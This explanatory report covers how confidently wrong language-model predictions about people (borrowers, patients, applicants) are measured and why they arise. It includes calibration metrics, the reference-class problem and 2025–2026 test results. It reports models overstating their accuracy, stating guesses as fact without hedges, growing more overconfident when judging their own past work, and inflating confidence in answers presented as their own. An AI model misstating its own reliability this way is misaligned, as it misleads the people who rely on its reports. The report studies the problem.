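# Confident errors in language-model predictions about individuals, and their effects on decisions about people

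## What it means to be confidently wrong about a person

A large language model is a computer program that has learned, from very large amounts of text, to predict which words come next. This lets it answer questions, and people now ask such models about other people. A doctor may ask whether a patient will deteriorate overnight, a recruiter whether an applicant will do well in the job, or a lender whether a borrower will repay. The model receives some recorded facts about the person, such as test results, a CV or a payment history, and answers a question that those facts do not settle. Such an answer is a prediction about an individual. Models often make these predictions with more confidence than their accuracy justifies.

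*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) argues that a prediction can be about something already settled, as long as the predictor has no access to the outcome. For example, a lump is already benign or malignant when a doctor describes it to a model, and a stranger's income is already on a tax return.

A false statement of fact is a different kind of error from an overconfident prediction. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) uses the usual word, hallucination, for a falsehood that a model reports confidently. If a chatbot reports that a man has been to prison when he has not, court records refute the claim at once. A predicted 90% chance of repayment is harder to refute, because it allows for one default in ten. Both kinds of error can do much the same harm, though. An employer may throw away a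 man's application after reading either that he has been in prison or that he is likely to steal.

In practice the two errors occur together, since a model can state a guess as if it were a fact. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) removed the subject from each of 142 factual questions, so that a question about Geronimo became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Five models asked for the missing detail or declined to answer on 33.7% of these prompts, and answered the rest. Of those answers, 52.0% were wrong, compared with 39.1% when the question was complete. Only 27 of the 471 answers mentioned the missing detail or stated what the model had assumed. These were trivia and exam questions, but a recruiter who asks a model about an applicant based on a one-page CV leaves out much more.

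### Three places to look for confidence

Confidence here means the probability a model assigns to its answer being right. It can be a probability inside the model, a number in the reply, or conveyed by the reply's wording.

The first of these is the token probability. A language model writes in short pieces of text called tokens, and before each one it assigns a probability to every possible next token. If a prompt ends with two options, A for "will repay" and B for "will not", a researcher with access to the model's internals can read the probabilities of A and B and rescale them to add up to 1. Raw values of 0.54 and 0.06 become 0.9 and 0.1. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, used this method on census records. In the example, the 0.9 is a risk score, the probability assigned to an outcome, good or bad, for a particular person. The risk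 score differs from the confidence when it is below one half. A borrower with a 0.4 chance of repaying gets the answer "will not repay", with confidence 0.6.

Companies that sell access to their models often hide token probabilities. Researchers can instead ask a model the same question ten times and count how often the most common answer appears, as Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) did in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*.

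Stated confidence is easier to get, because anyone can ask a model how sure it is. But the number it gives is also generated text, and the phrasing of the request may affect it, as ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) caution about their own test, *Confidence Bench*. Terranova and colleagues found that models favour multiples of five and sometimes state confidence below 25% on questions with four options, even though a random guess would be right 25% of the time.

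A model can also convey how confident it is through hedges such as "probably", "might" or "I am not entirely sure", which Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) call linguistic confidence in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*. Hedges suit ordinary conversation but are hard to convert into numbers. When Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers for the lowest and highest probability that a phrase suggested, the English ranges were on average 23 percentage points wide. Japanese readers also gave the most confident phrases lower probabilities than readers of most of the other languages did.

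An answer with no hedge also conveys confidence. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed 25 people obscure questions about capital cities along with the opening words of an AI's reply. The participants chose to rely on a plain "The answer is..." nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on an opening that expressed certainty. This reliance can mislead people because models don't always hedge when they are guessing. In the experiment by Sadi and colleagues, 75.3% of the wrong answers carried no hedge.

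Token probabilities, stated numbers and hedged wording can disagree about how confident a model is. Terranova and colleagues compared the three across 23 versions of small and medium-sized models. On multiple-choice questions, token probabilities were closest to the models' real accuracy and stated numbers were furthest from it. In a smaller check with open-ended answers, hedged wording did somewhat better than token probabilities, which in free text partly measure how fluent a sentence is. So the answer to how confident a model was about a borrower depends on which measure is used.

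### Calibration and the scores built on it

Confidence deserves trust to the extent that it matches what happens. A model is calibrated if, of all the people to whom it gives a score of 0.7, about 70% have the outcome, and likewise for every other score it uses. In symbols, with Y = 1 when the outcome occurs:

P(Y = 1 | score = r) = r, for every score r in use.

If a model gives each of ten borrowers a 0.9 chance of repaying, its scores add up to nine expected repayments. If six repay, that total is three too high. Four standard measures quantify this result in different ways.

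Overconfidence is average confidence minus average accuracy, when the difference is positive. If a model answers "will repay" ten times with an average confidence of 0.9 and is right six times, its overconfidence is 0.3. Opposite errors can cancel out in this measure, so a model that is 20 points too sure about tenants and 20 points too unsure about an equal number of homeowners scores zero.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, closes part of that gap. It sorts the n cases into groups by confidence, often ten groups of equal width, takes the absolute difference between accuracy and average confidence in each, and weights it by the number of cases in the group, nₖ:

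ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / n) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|.

All ten borrowers fall into one group, so ECE is also 0.3. Cruz and colleagues compute ECE from risk scores instead, comparing the average score in each group with the share who had the outcome. With either method, the result depends on how the groups are divided, because errors in opposite directions cancel within a group.

The Brier score needs no groups. It is the average squared difference between the probability pᵢ given to each person and the outcome yᵢ, coded 1 or 0, and lower is better:

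Brier score = (1/n) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)².

Each of the six borrowers who repaid contributes 0.1² = 0.01, and each of the four who defaulted contributes 0.9² = 0.81. The total is 3.3, which divided by ten borrowers gives a Brier score of 0.33. If the model had given everyone a 0.6 probability of repaying, each borrower who repaid would have contributed 0.16 and each who defaulted 0.36, for a score of 0.24.

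AUC, short for "area under the curve", ignores the size of the numbers and looks only at their order. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it:

AUC = P(score of a person with the outcome > score of a person without it), counting ties as one half.

Researchers use AUC to measure whether right answers come with more confidence than wrong ones. An AUC of 1 means confidence ranks every right answer above every wrong one, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance. The unprompted hedges that Sadi and colleagues coded had an AUC of 0.56, so they would have given a reader very little help in telling right answers from wrong ones.

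The table applies all four measures to the same ten borrowers under four ways of scoring them.

| Scores given | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to everyone | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 to everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 to five people, of whom four repay; 0.4 to the other five, of whom two repay | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 0.99 to the six who repay; 0.95 to the four who default | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 1.00 |

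The 0.6 in the second row is the base rate, the share of a population that has the outcome. Predicting the base rate for everyone is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a lender choose between applicants. The predictions in the bottom row rank every good borrower above every bad one, but they are poorly calibrated, and a lender who took them at face value would lend to all ten.

In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2014) compares two weather forecasters in a town where it rains every second day. One announces a 50% chance of rain every evening. The other has a crystal ball, announces 0% or 100%, and is always right. Both are calibrated overall, but checking only the odd-numbered days exposes the first forecaster, whose forecasts still average 50% even though it rained on either all of those days or none. A claim of good calibration is therefore of little use without some measure of ranking or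 results for subgroups.

### Uncertainty that remains

The Brier score of 0.24 in the second row may look poor for a model that made no calibration error. It has a simple explanation. If everyone in a group receives the same probability p, and a share q of them have the outcome, the Brier score works out as

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term is the penalty for reporting the wrong probability, and it is zero when p equals q. This makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. The second term is the same whatever the forecaster reports. For the ten borrowers, the original score of 0.33 splits into 0.09 for the inflated confidence and 0.24 because people who looked alike behaved differently.

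That second part is irreducible uncertainty. Two applicants with the same recorded features can turn out differently, and no analysis of those features can tell them apart. Michael and colleagues asked models to guess a person's age at death from sex and current age, and to give the chance that the guess would fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. According to US life tables, even the best possible guesses would succeed only 56.8% of the time on average. This problem is easy to miss with ordinary benchmark questions, because each has one correct answer and a model that knows the material should be confident. Cruz and colleagues observe that the best possible predictor would often give low-confidence answers to questions about people.

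Uncertainty is "irreducible" only relative to the information that has been recorded. In the third row of the table, an extra fact about the borrowers split them into a safer and a riskier half, which lowered the Brier score from 0.24 to 0.20. Höltgen recalls that in the 1960s Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that used information other players ignored to predict roulette better than the usual equal odds. More data about a person may improve a prediction in the same way, though this isn't guaranteed, and a more fluent answer from the same data adds no information.

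### From the group to the person

Höltgen writes that calibration tells a user "how many events will occur, without telling you which ones". That may be enough for a lender with ten equal loans, since each repayment is worth the same. But a borrower with one application cares whether her own loan would be repaid, which calibration leaves open.

More testing cannot show whether a 0.6 chance of repaying was right for any one borrower, because each borrower goes through the twelve months only once and the record shows only whether they repaid. If six of the ten borrowers repay, each may have had a 0.6 chance, or six may have been bound to repay and four bound to default, with nothing on file to tell them apart. The repayment records would look the same in both cases. In *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022) use a similar example about rain to show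 that outcomes alone cannot reveal an individual probability.

If a model gives a borrower a 0.9 probability of repaying and she defaults, the prediction was confident and wrong. But a calibrated model is also wrong in one out of ten such cases, so a single failure is weak evidence of overconfidence, which can be detected only across many people. Likewise, good calibration over thousands of borrowers does not guarantee that the probability given to any one of them is accurate.

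### One person, many groups

Judging a person by similar people can give different answers depending on which group is used, because everyone belongs to many groups and the groups have different base rates. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. John Venn discussed it in the nineteenth century and Hans Reichenbach in the twentieth.

*Does calibration mean what they say it means* (Hu, 2024) gives the example of Emily, a 20-year-old white woman to whom an algorithm has given a risk score of 8 out of 10. Among white people with that score, 80% have the outcome, as do 80% of 20-year-olds with that score. The figure is 67.5% for women and 70% for white women aged 20. The algorithm is calibrated by race and by age, but Emily's score still corresponds to three different probabilities. Calibration within every possible group would remove the ambiguity, but only a perfect predictor could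 achieve it, because for any other predictor one can define a group made up of the people it got wrong.

*From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* quotes Reichenbach's advice to use the narrowest class "for which suitable statistics can be compiled". Doctors do roughly this. When Angelina Jolie wrote in 2013 that her doctors had put her risk of breast cancer at 87%, the figure presumably came from women with the same gene mutation. But the narrower the class, the fewer people it contains. Dawid considers the risk that a man named Sam will die within a year. Matching on age, sex, smoking, diet and exercise gives a sensible group, but each further detail shrinks it, until only Sam is left and there is no frequency to report.

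Sometimes neither group is narrower than the other. Dawid also imagines a student, Karl, about to sit a statistics exam. One could estimate his chance of failing from the rate at which he fails his other exams, or from the rate at which other students fail statistics. Both are reasonable, and they will usually differ.

Judging a person by a badly chosen reference class can be unjust as well as inaccurate. *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (2024) recounts how a woman at a club assumed that a man named Franklin was an attendant because he was the same race as the club's attendants. She would have done better to consider whether he was wearing a uniform or dinner dress.

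Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about how much of this problem can be fixed. Hu cites the philosopher Alan Hájek, who thinks the prospects for a theory of the "right" reference class are poor. Roth and colleagues are more hopeful about disputes between models. If two models disagree about many people, their method finds a large group for which the average predictions differ and checks how many in that group had the outcome. At least one model's average must be wrong, and correcting that model lowers its squared error. After a limited number of rounds, the two models agree about almost everyone, though they may still be wrong. For the few people about whom the models still differ, Roth and colleagues suggest asking human experts or giving the person the benefit of the doubt. Höltgen treats every probability as the output of a method of prediction, which includes the choice of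 what to notice about a case. On this view, two doctors who sort the same patient into different categories get different probabilities, and there is no true probability that either has misread.

The last view has a practical advantage because it directs attention to the method, which people can inspect and test. A doctor with a table of mutation carriers can name the group that the 87% describes. When a language model processes a CV and returns "85% likely to succeed", the output typically doesn't specify a group, so the recruiter cannot tell whether the figure reflects engineers, recent graduates, or people with similar CVs. Cruz and colleagues dealt with this by specifying the population in every prompt (US residents surveyed in 2018), because one set of scores cannot in general be calibrated to several populations at once.

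## How much language models overestimate their accuracy, and why

Researchers measure overconfidence by testing models on hundreds or thousands of questions with known answers. Most of these questions concern facts, images or computer code, because such answers are easier to mark than predictions about people. The results still give a first idea of how far to trust a model's confidence about a patient or a job applicant. In several 2025 tests, models overestimated their accuracy by a wide margin. Results from 2026 are more mixed, with some models close to calibrated on one task and far off on another.

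### Tests of models and people in 2025

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, used a program to combine facts from Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia, into 10,000 yes-or-no questions that models were unlikely to have seen in training. Five models answered the questions and gave the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5, an early model from OpenAI, was right 35% of the time, worse than tossing a coin, but its average confidence was 94%. The most accurate model, OpenAI's o1, was right 73% of the time with an average confidence of 95%. The other three, GPT-4o and two small Llama models from Meta, were overconfident by 23 to 33 percentage points. The best and worst models had almost the same average confidence, so a user could not have used it to tell which was more accurate.

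The researchers also recruited people online to answer ten of the questions each. These participants got 66% right with an average confidence of 70%, so they were overconfident by only 4 points. When they stated 100% confidence, they were right 81% of the time, about the same as GPT-4o. They differed from the models in how they handled doubtful cases. They put their chances at 50:50 in nearly 35% of their answers, and were right in 54% of those. The models rarely stated such low confidence, and small drops in their confidence went with large drops in accuracy. According to the line that Sun and colleagues fitted to the results, GPT-4o was right about 80% of the time when it stated 100% confidence, but only about 54% of the time when it stated 90%, which most readers would take for near certainty. People and models were also unsure about different questions (the correlation between their confidence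 was only 0.08), so a user's own doubts are a poor guide to where a model is likely to fail.

People also correct their overconfidence better than chatbots do after finishing a task. Trent Cash and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University compared people with four chatbots over two years, as Bittel reports in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, an article from the university. Both groups predicted how well they would do at trivia, at forecasting American football games and Academy Awards, or at recognising hand-drawn sketches, and both tended to overestimate. When asked afterwards how well they had done, people lowered their estimates closer to their real scores, while the chatbots tended to become more overconfident. In one extreme case, Google's Gemini predicted that it would recognise 10.03 of 20 sketches on average, recognised 0.93, and then estimated that it had recognised 14.40. The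 football and awards questions are the closest to predictions about individuals, because the events had not happened yet when the chatbots answered.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before attempting it. Every model they tested, from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, predicted more successes than it achieved. Most models did better than chance at giving higher probabilities to the tasks they could solve. More capable models were not generally less overconfident, though within Anthropic's Claude family overconfidence fell steadily as capability rose.

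In a second experiment, models could accept or decline nine simulated contracts in a row, each of which paid $1 for a solved task and cost $1 for a failed one. The researchers chose the tasks so that a model had an even chance of solving each one, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. The models' choices made sense given the probabilities they stated, but those probabilities were too high, so they made poor decisions. After seeing the results of earlier contracts, Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned to decline more often and earned more, but GPT-4.1 hardly changed. All of them still estimated their average chance of success at above one half. On longer software tasks, every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked.

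### Mixed results in 2026

For Confidence Bench, ffrench-Constant and colleagues put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models. Some needed spatial reasoning or exact calculation, some asked for a particular word in a well-known book, and some were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro shared the best Brier score, 0.103 (lower is better), and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model of the same generation as Gemini 3.1 Pro, had the worst, 0.367. Someone who guessed among the four options and always stated 25% confidence would score 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, and five of the models did worse. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories of question. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, but one person's score is weak evidence of how models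 compare with people.

Larger models in this test did better than smaller ones from the same family. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.141 when set to reason briefly before answering and improved to about 0.12 when set to reason for longer. Barkan and colleagues had found no such benefit from reasoning on software tasks, so the benefit may depend on the kind of question.

*Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a drop in overconfidence over only four weeks, between 14 models tested in June and five newer ones tested in July. Each model judged whether 198 portraits were real photographs or AI-generated. Most of the June models were overconfident. The worst, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, had an average confidence of 87.5% and an accuracy of 58.3%, with real and generated portraits weighted equally. Three others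 were underconfident by 3 to 7 points. The July models ranged from 5.7 points underconfident to 3.3 points overconfident, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol was off by only 0.1 points. Most of the July models were also noticeably more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, which had been rare in June.

These models were well calibrated on average, but their errors fell unevenly across the portraits. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 identified every generated image but also labelled 22.7% of the real photographs as AI. If a website used it to screen profile pictures, the site might falsely accuse more than a fifth of the users who uploaded real photographs. When the researchers changed the four example images at the start of the prompt, about a quarter of the portraits received a different verdict at least once. Of the people who had taken the same test, 49.1% reported relying on intuition,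 but the models' written explanations almost never mentioned intuition or doubt.

The same two models performed differently on financial documents. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked models 41 questions about a fictional collection of reports, memos and minutes, three times each. GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when it received only the relevant documents, averaging about 92% confidence and getting 89% of its answers right, but became mildly overconfident when irrelevant documents were added. The test is small, and its automatic marking rejected some correct answers because of their wording, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million", which makes models look more overconfident than they are. With irrelevant documents included, 72% of the wrong answers from six models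 were given with at least 80% confidence, but this share fell to about 50% after a provisional re-marking.

The largest gap was in mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unproved conjectures from geometric analysis. They told it to pick only problems it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to state a probability for each. They then removed problems that were already solved or badly stated, leaving 87. The model's probabilities for these averaged 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it settled nine (10.3%), with computer-checked proofs. Settling nine is impressive, but the forecasts were poor, since stating 50% every time would have given a better Brier score (0.25 instead of 0.351).

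The probabilities were still useful for ranking, with an AUC of 0.714. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it had given at least a 75% chance of success, and only 5 of the other 70. The way it chose the problems may also have widened the gap between its estimates and its results, because when anyone picks the items with the highest estimates, some are picked because their estimates were too high. A recruiter who shortlists the applicants with the highest predicted performance has the same problem.

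| Study | Task | Who answered | Average confidence | Right | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Yes-or-no reasoning | GPT-3.5 | 94% | 35% | +59 |
| Sun and colleagues | Yes-or-no reasoning | o1 | 95% | 73% | +22 |
| Sun and colleagues | Yes-or-no reasoning | People | 70% | 66% | +4 |
| Kim and colleagues | Real or AI portraits | Llama 4 Maverick | 87.5% | 58.3% | +29.2 |
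| Kim and colleagues | Real or AI portraits | Claude Fable 5 | 82.9% | 88.6% | −5.7 |
| Kim and colleagues | Real or AI portraits | GPT-5.6-sol | 92.9% | 92.8% | +0.1 |
| Sánchez | Financial documents | GPT-5.6-sol | about 98% | about 82% | +16 |
| Khaitan and colleagues | Open conjectures | ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | 61.7% | 10.3% | +51.4 |

The last three rows show how much overconfidence depends on the task. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models were 93% accurate on portraits and 10% accurate on conjectures, but their average confidence fell only from 93% to 62%. Psychologists call this tendency for overconfidence to grow with difficulty the hard–easy effect, and it also appears in the lifespan test by Michael and colleagues. Good calibration on one task therefore doesn't guarantee good calibration on another, so the portrait result doesn't show how far to trust the same model's confidence about a borrower.

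### Forecasts that look too cautious

Language models also seem to be underconfident sometimes. FutureSearch's *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* describes forecasts in which Claude Opus 4.6 reached the right conclusion and then discounted it. One question, set in October 2025, was whether New York City's mayoral election would draw more than 1.3 million ballots. The model multiplied the 1.1 million ballots in the primary by the historical ratio of 1.22 and got 1.34 million. It then dismissed the ratio as unstable and gave turnout above 1.3 million a 25% chance. Turnout was more than 2 million. The model also gave a United Nations ceasefire resolution an 8% chance of passing, after describing the route by which it later passed.

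These examples come from a review of 130 of the model's worst forecasts, so they cannot show how common the error is. Whether they count as underconfidence also depends on the definition. FutureSearch, a company that runs a forecasting benchmark, uses the word because the forecasts did not go as far as the model's own analysis supported. But an 8% chance that a resolution will pass amounts to 92% confidence that it will not, which makes this a confident error. Likewise, an 8% chance that a patient will deteriorate may sound cautious, but it amounts to 92% confidence that the patient will not get worse.

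### Training on preferred answers

Language models often start out fairly well calibrated. The first phase of training, which produces a base model, scores their token probabilities with a proper scoring rule, so a model scores best by giving a 70% probability to a word that follows in 70% of similar passages. Developers then train the base model to follow requests and give answers that people prefer, which turns it into an instruction-tuned model. In a common method, human raters compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The developers then train the language model to earn high scores from it. If the raters favour assured answers, the reward model will give those answers higher scores, and the language model will learn to sound sure.

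*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. It used the token probabilities of all four options to calculate expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Instruction tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points but also raised ECE by 13.1 points. For Qwen3 4B, a small Alibaba model, ECE rose from 4% to 24% while accuracy improved by only 2 points. Presenting the questions as a chat added another 2.7 points to the average ECE. Cruz and colleagues likewise got more extreme scores from instruction-tuned models on census records.

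This comparison is close to an experiment, because both versions of each model share the same first phase of training. But instruction tuning changes many things at once, so the comparison cannot isolate human preferences as the cause. More direct evidence comes from Leng and colleagues (2025), cited by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, who found that reward models often score confident responses higher whether or not they are correct. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also cite a different explanation from Xiao and colleagues (2025), in which training towards one preferred answer lowers the probability of the alternatives, some of which may be correct. Both processes could occur in the same model.

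### Grading with no credit for "I don't know"

Developers compare models on benchmarks, and most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. If a model's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing scores p points on average and "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing has the higher expected score even if p is only 0.01. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues prove a general version of this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They also reviewed influential benchmarks and found only one, WildBench, that gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the same argument and lists eight widely cited benchmarks that use right-or-wrong grading, including tests of mathematics and programming.

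A penalty for wrong answers would change the calculation. If a wrong answer costs k points, a guess earns on average

p − k(1 − p),

which is above zero only when p > k / (1 + k). With a penalty of one point, a model should answer only if its guess is more likely to be right than wrong. With a penalty of nine points, p must be above 0.9. A doctor who would rather hear nothing than a wrong diagnosis has a large k in mind, but a model developed to do well on ordinary benchmarks has learned under a k of zero.

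This reasoning explains why a model would answer when it should abstain. It explains less well why the model gives a confidence of 95% instead of 60%, because a benchmark that ignores confidence scores both the same. The case also rests on a proof about incentives and a survey of benchmarks, not on an experiment that retrained a model under different grading. The contract experiment by Barkan and colleagues suggests that telling a model about a penalty is not enough. A failed contract cost as much as a successful one earned, so k was 1, but the models overestimated p too much to apply the rule well.

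### How the stated number arises

Other researchers have looked inside models to find where the stated confidence comes from. A language model processes text in dozens of successive layers. At each token, the layers produce long lists of numbers, called activations, which later layers use. Researchers can overwrite some of these activations and see whether the stated confidence changes. This gives better evidence of a cause than a correlation between activations and confidence.

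Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, used interventions to find out when a model computes its confidence. They mainly studied Google's Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions. Each prompt contained a question, the model's answer, a line break and then a place for a confidence rating. A language model processes each token using only the text up to that point. If it assessed its answer only at the moment of rating, the line break should have no special role. The researchers tested this by copying the activations at the line break after a low-confidence answer to the line break after a high-confidence answer. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer were unchanged. Copying activations at the next token had no such effect.

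The researchers then blocked the model's attention to particular parts of the prompt while it produced the rating. Blocking an unimportant token changed about 10% of ratings, and blocking the question and answer had no more effect than that. In a shortened prompt, blocking the line break changed up to about 21%. The model seems to form an assessment as it finishes its answer, store it, and retrieve it when it has to give a rating. The effect is modest, so other mechanisms may also contribute, as Kumaran and colleagues acknowledge.

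They also found that the token probabilities of an answer explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. This part of the study is correlational, but it helps explain why token probabilities and stated confidence can differ for the same answer.

An assessment formed in this way could still be accurate, so it does not explain why confidence is so often too high. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the components that inflate confidence in two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. They took questions that a model had answered wrongly and replaced the wrong answer in the prompt with the correct one. In some cases the model then gave a much lower confidence rating than it had given its own wrong answer. They used these cases to find the internal connections that pushed the rating up. Disabling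 those connections, which made up less than 0.6% of the total, removed 74% to 79% of the models' internal preference for high numbers over low ones.

Zhao and colleagues then weakened the influence of the ten most important components while the models rated their answers. On one set of trivia questions, this lowered expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.57 to 0.02 in the Llama model and from 0.49 to 0.11 in the Qwen model. The improvement was smaller on MMLU, where ECE fell by about 57% in Llama and 33% in Qwen. Mostly the same components mattered across question sets, and the pattern recurred in a larger Qwen model. When the researchers substituted other answers, the components responded to whichever answer was in the prompt, largely regardless of whether it was correct.

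These interventions show that the components cause inflated ratings in the models tested. A lower ECE does not mean the corrected ratings separate right answers from wrong ones any better, because rating every answer at the model's overall accuracy also gives a low ECE. Zhao and colleagues think instruction tuning may have strengthened the tendency to inflate ratings, but they did not compare models before and after tuning.

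Zhao and colleagues' result is hard to reconcile with that of Kumaran and colleagues, who concluded that stated confidence reflects a fairly sophisticated evaluation of the answer. The choice of models may explain some of the difference. Gemma 3 27B was already reasonably well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.12, and Zhao and colleagues searched for their components among confident mistakes. Both could be right if a model first evaluates its answer and something else then raises the stated confidence. This would fit the conjecture study, where the probabilities ranked the problems usefully but were far too high. Neither group tested this explanation.

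Sun and colleagues propose another cause, which they did not test either. They argue that a model cannot detect what its training data left out, so it evaluates an answer only against what it has learned. A person asked about a Roman emperor, by contrast, may realise that they know little about Roman history. If this argument is right, predictions about individuals should be especially prone to overconfidence, because most of the facts that will decide the outcome are missing from both the training data and the prompt. Results from the unknowable questions in Confidence Bench are evidence against a strong version of the argument, since the better models gave many of those answers a confidence of about 25%, as a person who was guessing would.

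### Extra confidence in the model's own answers

A model's confidence also depends on who appears to have given the answer. A chatbot receives a conversation with labels that separate the user's words from its own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed six instruction-tuned models the same questions and answers, with each answer placed once in the user's message and once in the model's reply, and asked how confident the model was that the answer was correct. Little else differed between the prompts, so the experiment directly tested the effect of apparent authorship.

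Confidence was higher when the answer appeared to be the model's own. The average difference was 16 percentage points when the researchers measured confidence by the token probability of "true", 18 points when they asked for a percentage, and 27 points when they asked for a phrase such as "somewhat high". OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed the same effect, with differences of 8 to 22 points. The effect also appeared, usually in a weaker form, on mathematics problems and on questions without a list of options.

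For each question, the researchers presented all four options in turn as the model's own answer, although the model had not actually chosen most of them. Only one option could be correct, so the four confidences should have added up to 100%. They added up to between 198% and 315%, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. A total of 315% means an average confidence of 79% in options that are right only a quarter of the time. When the researchers presented the options as the user's answers, the totals fell to between 135% and 243%, so presenting them as the model's own explains only part of the excess.

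The direction of the effect is surprising because chatbots are known for agreeing too readily with their users, which should make them more confident in a user's answer than in their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats having given an answer as a sign that the answer is good, since otherwise it would have given a different one. Their experiment establishes the effect but not this explanation. The effect might also help explain why the chatbots in Cash and colleagues' study became more overconfident after answering, though that study did not test for it.

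In ordinary use, when people ask a chatbot how confident it is, they are nearly always asking about its own answer, which inflates the rating. This happens when a doctor asks for a diagnosis and then asks, "How sure are you?" If the doctor instead asks about rival diagnoses one at a time, the model may rate several as probable even though the patient can have only one.

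## Tests on incomes, lifespans and other outcomes of real people

A model's confidence in a prediction about a person should depend on how well anyone could predict that person's life from the recorded facts. The best-known test of this, the Fragile Families Challenge, predates today's chatbots. It used data from the Fragile Families and Child Wellbeing Study, which followed more than 4,200 American families for 15 years after the birth of a child and interviewed them six times. In 2017, the organisers gave researchers the data collected up to age 9 and invited them to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the teenager's school grades and perseverance, and whether the family had suffered material hardship or eviction.

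*Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) reports that 160 teams took part. Their methods ranged from conventional statistics to complex machine learning, and the organisers scored their predictions for families whose outcomes the teams had not seen. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports that all the submitted models performed poorly. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), even the winning model hardly beat a simple baseline and predicted little more than the average outcome.

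Some of the outcomes were rare, which can make poor forecasts look good. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* gives base rates of 21% for a layoff, 23% for job training and 6% for eviction. A forecaster who predicted that no family would face eviction would therefore be right about 94% of them. Giving every family a 6% chance would earn a Brier score of 0.06 × 0.94, or about 0.056, without picking out a single family at greater risk. The organisers allowed for this by measuring how much a model improved on such a baseline:

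skill = 1 − (model's Brier score / Brier score of the base rate).

A skill of 0 means that the model adds nothing to the base rate, and 1 means that it is always right.

One possible reason for the poor results is that too much happens to a family in the six years between the last data and the outcome. In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 families from the study to look for reasons, and concluded that the sources of unpredictability they found may apply broadly. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (2026) describes a similar test on hundreds of life outcomes instead of the original six. Thousands of models were trained for each outcome, and the predictions were again poor.

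The base rate can justify high confidence about someone's life, such as being 94% sure that a family will avoid eviction. But confidence well above the base rate needs strong evidence about the particular person, and even nine years of data on each family contained little such evidence.

### What a model's general knowledge is worth

A language model has one advantage over the algorithms in the Challenge because its training text contains a great deal about how people live. Gao, Han and Liang (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, measured the value of this knowledge by working out how many people's data an ordinary algorithm would need to predict equally well. They used the 2021 wave of the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running survey of American households. They described each respondent, for example as a 37-year-old married man in Tennessee who works in engineering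 and has one child. They asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to answer as that person whether they owned or rented their home.

The researchers also trained conventional algorithms on groups of N respondents and tested them on everyone else. If e(N) is an algorithm's average error after training on N people, the language model's equivalent sample size is

N* = the smallest N for which e(N) ≤ the language model's error.

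The table gives the lowest values of N* consistent with the data at 95% confidence, for two kinds of algorithm.

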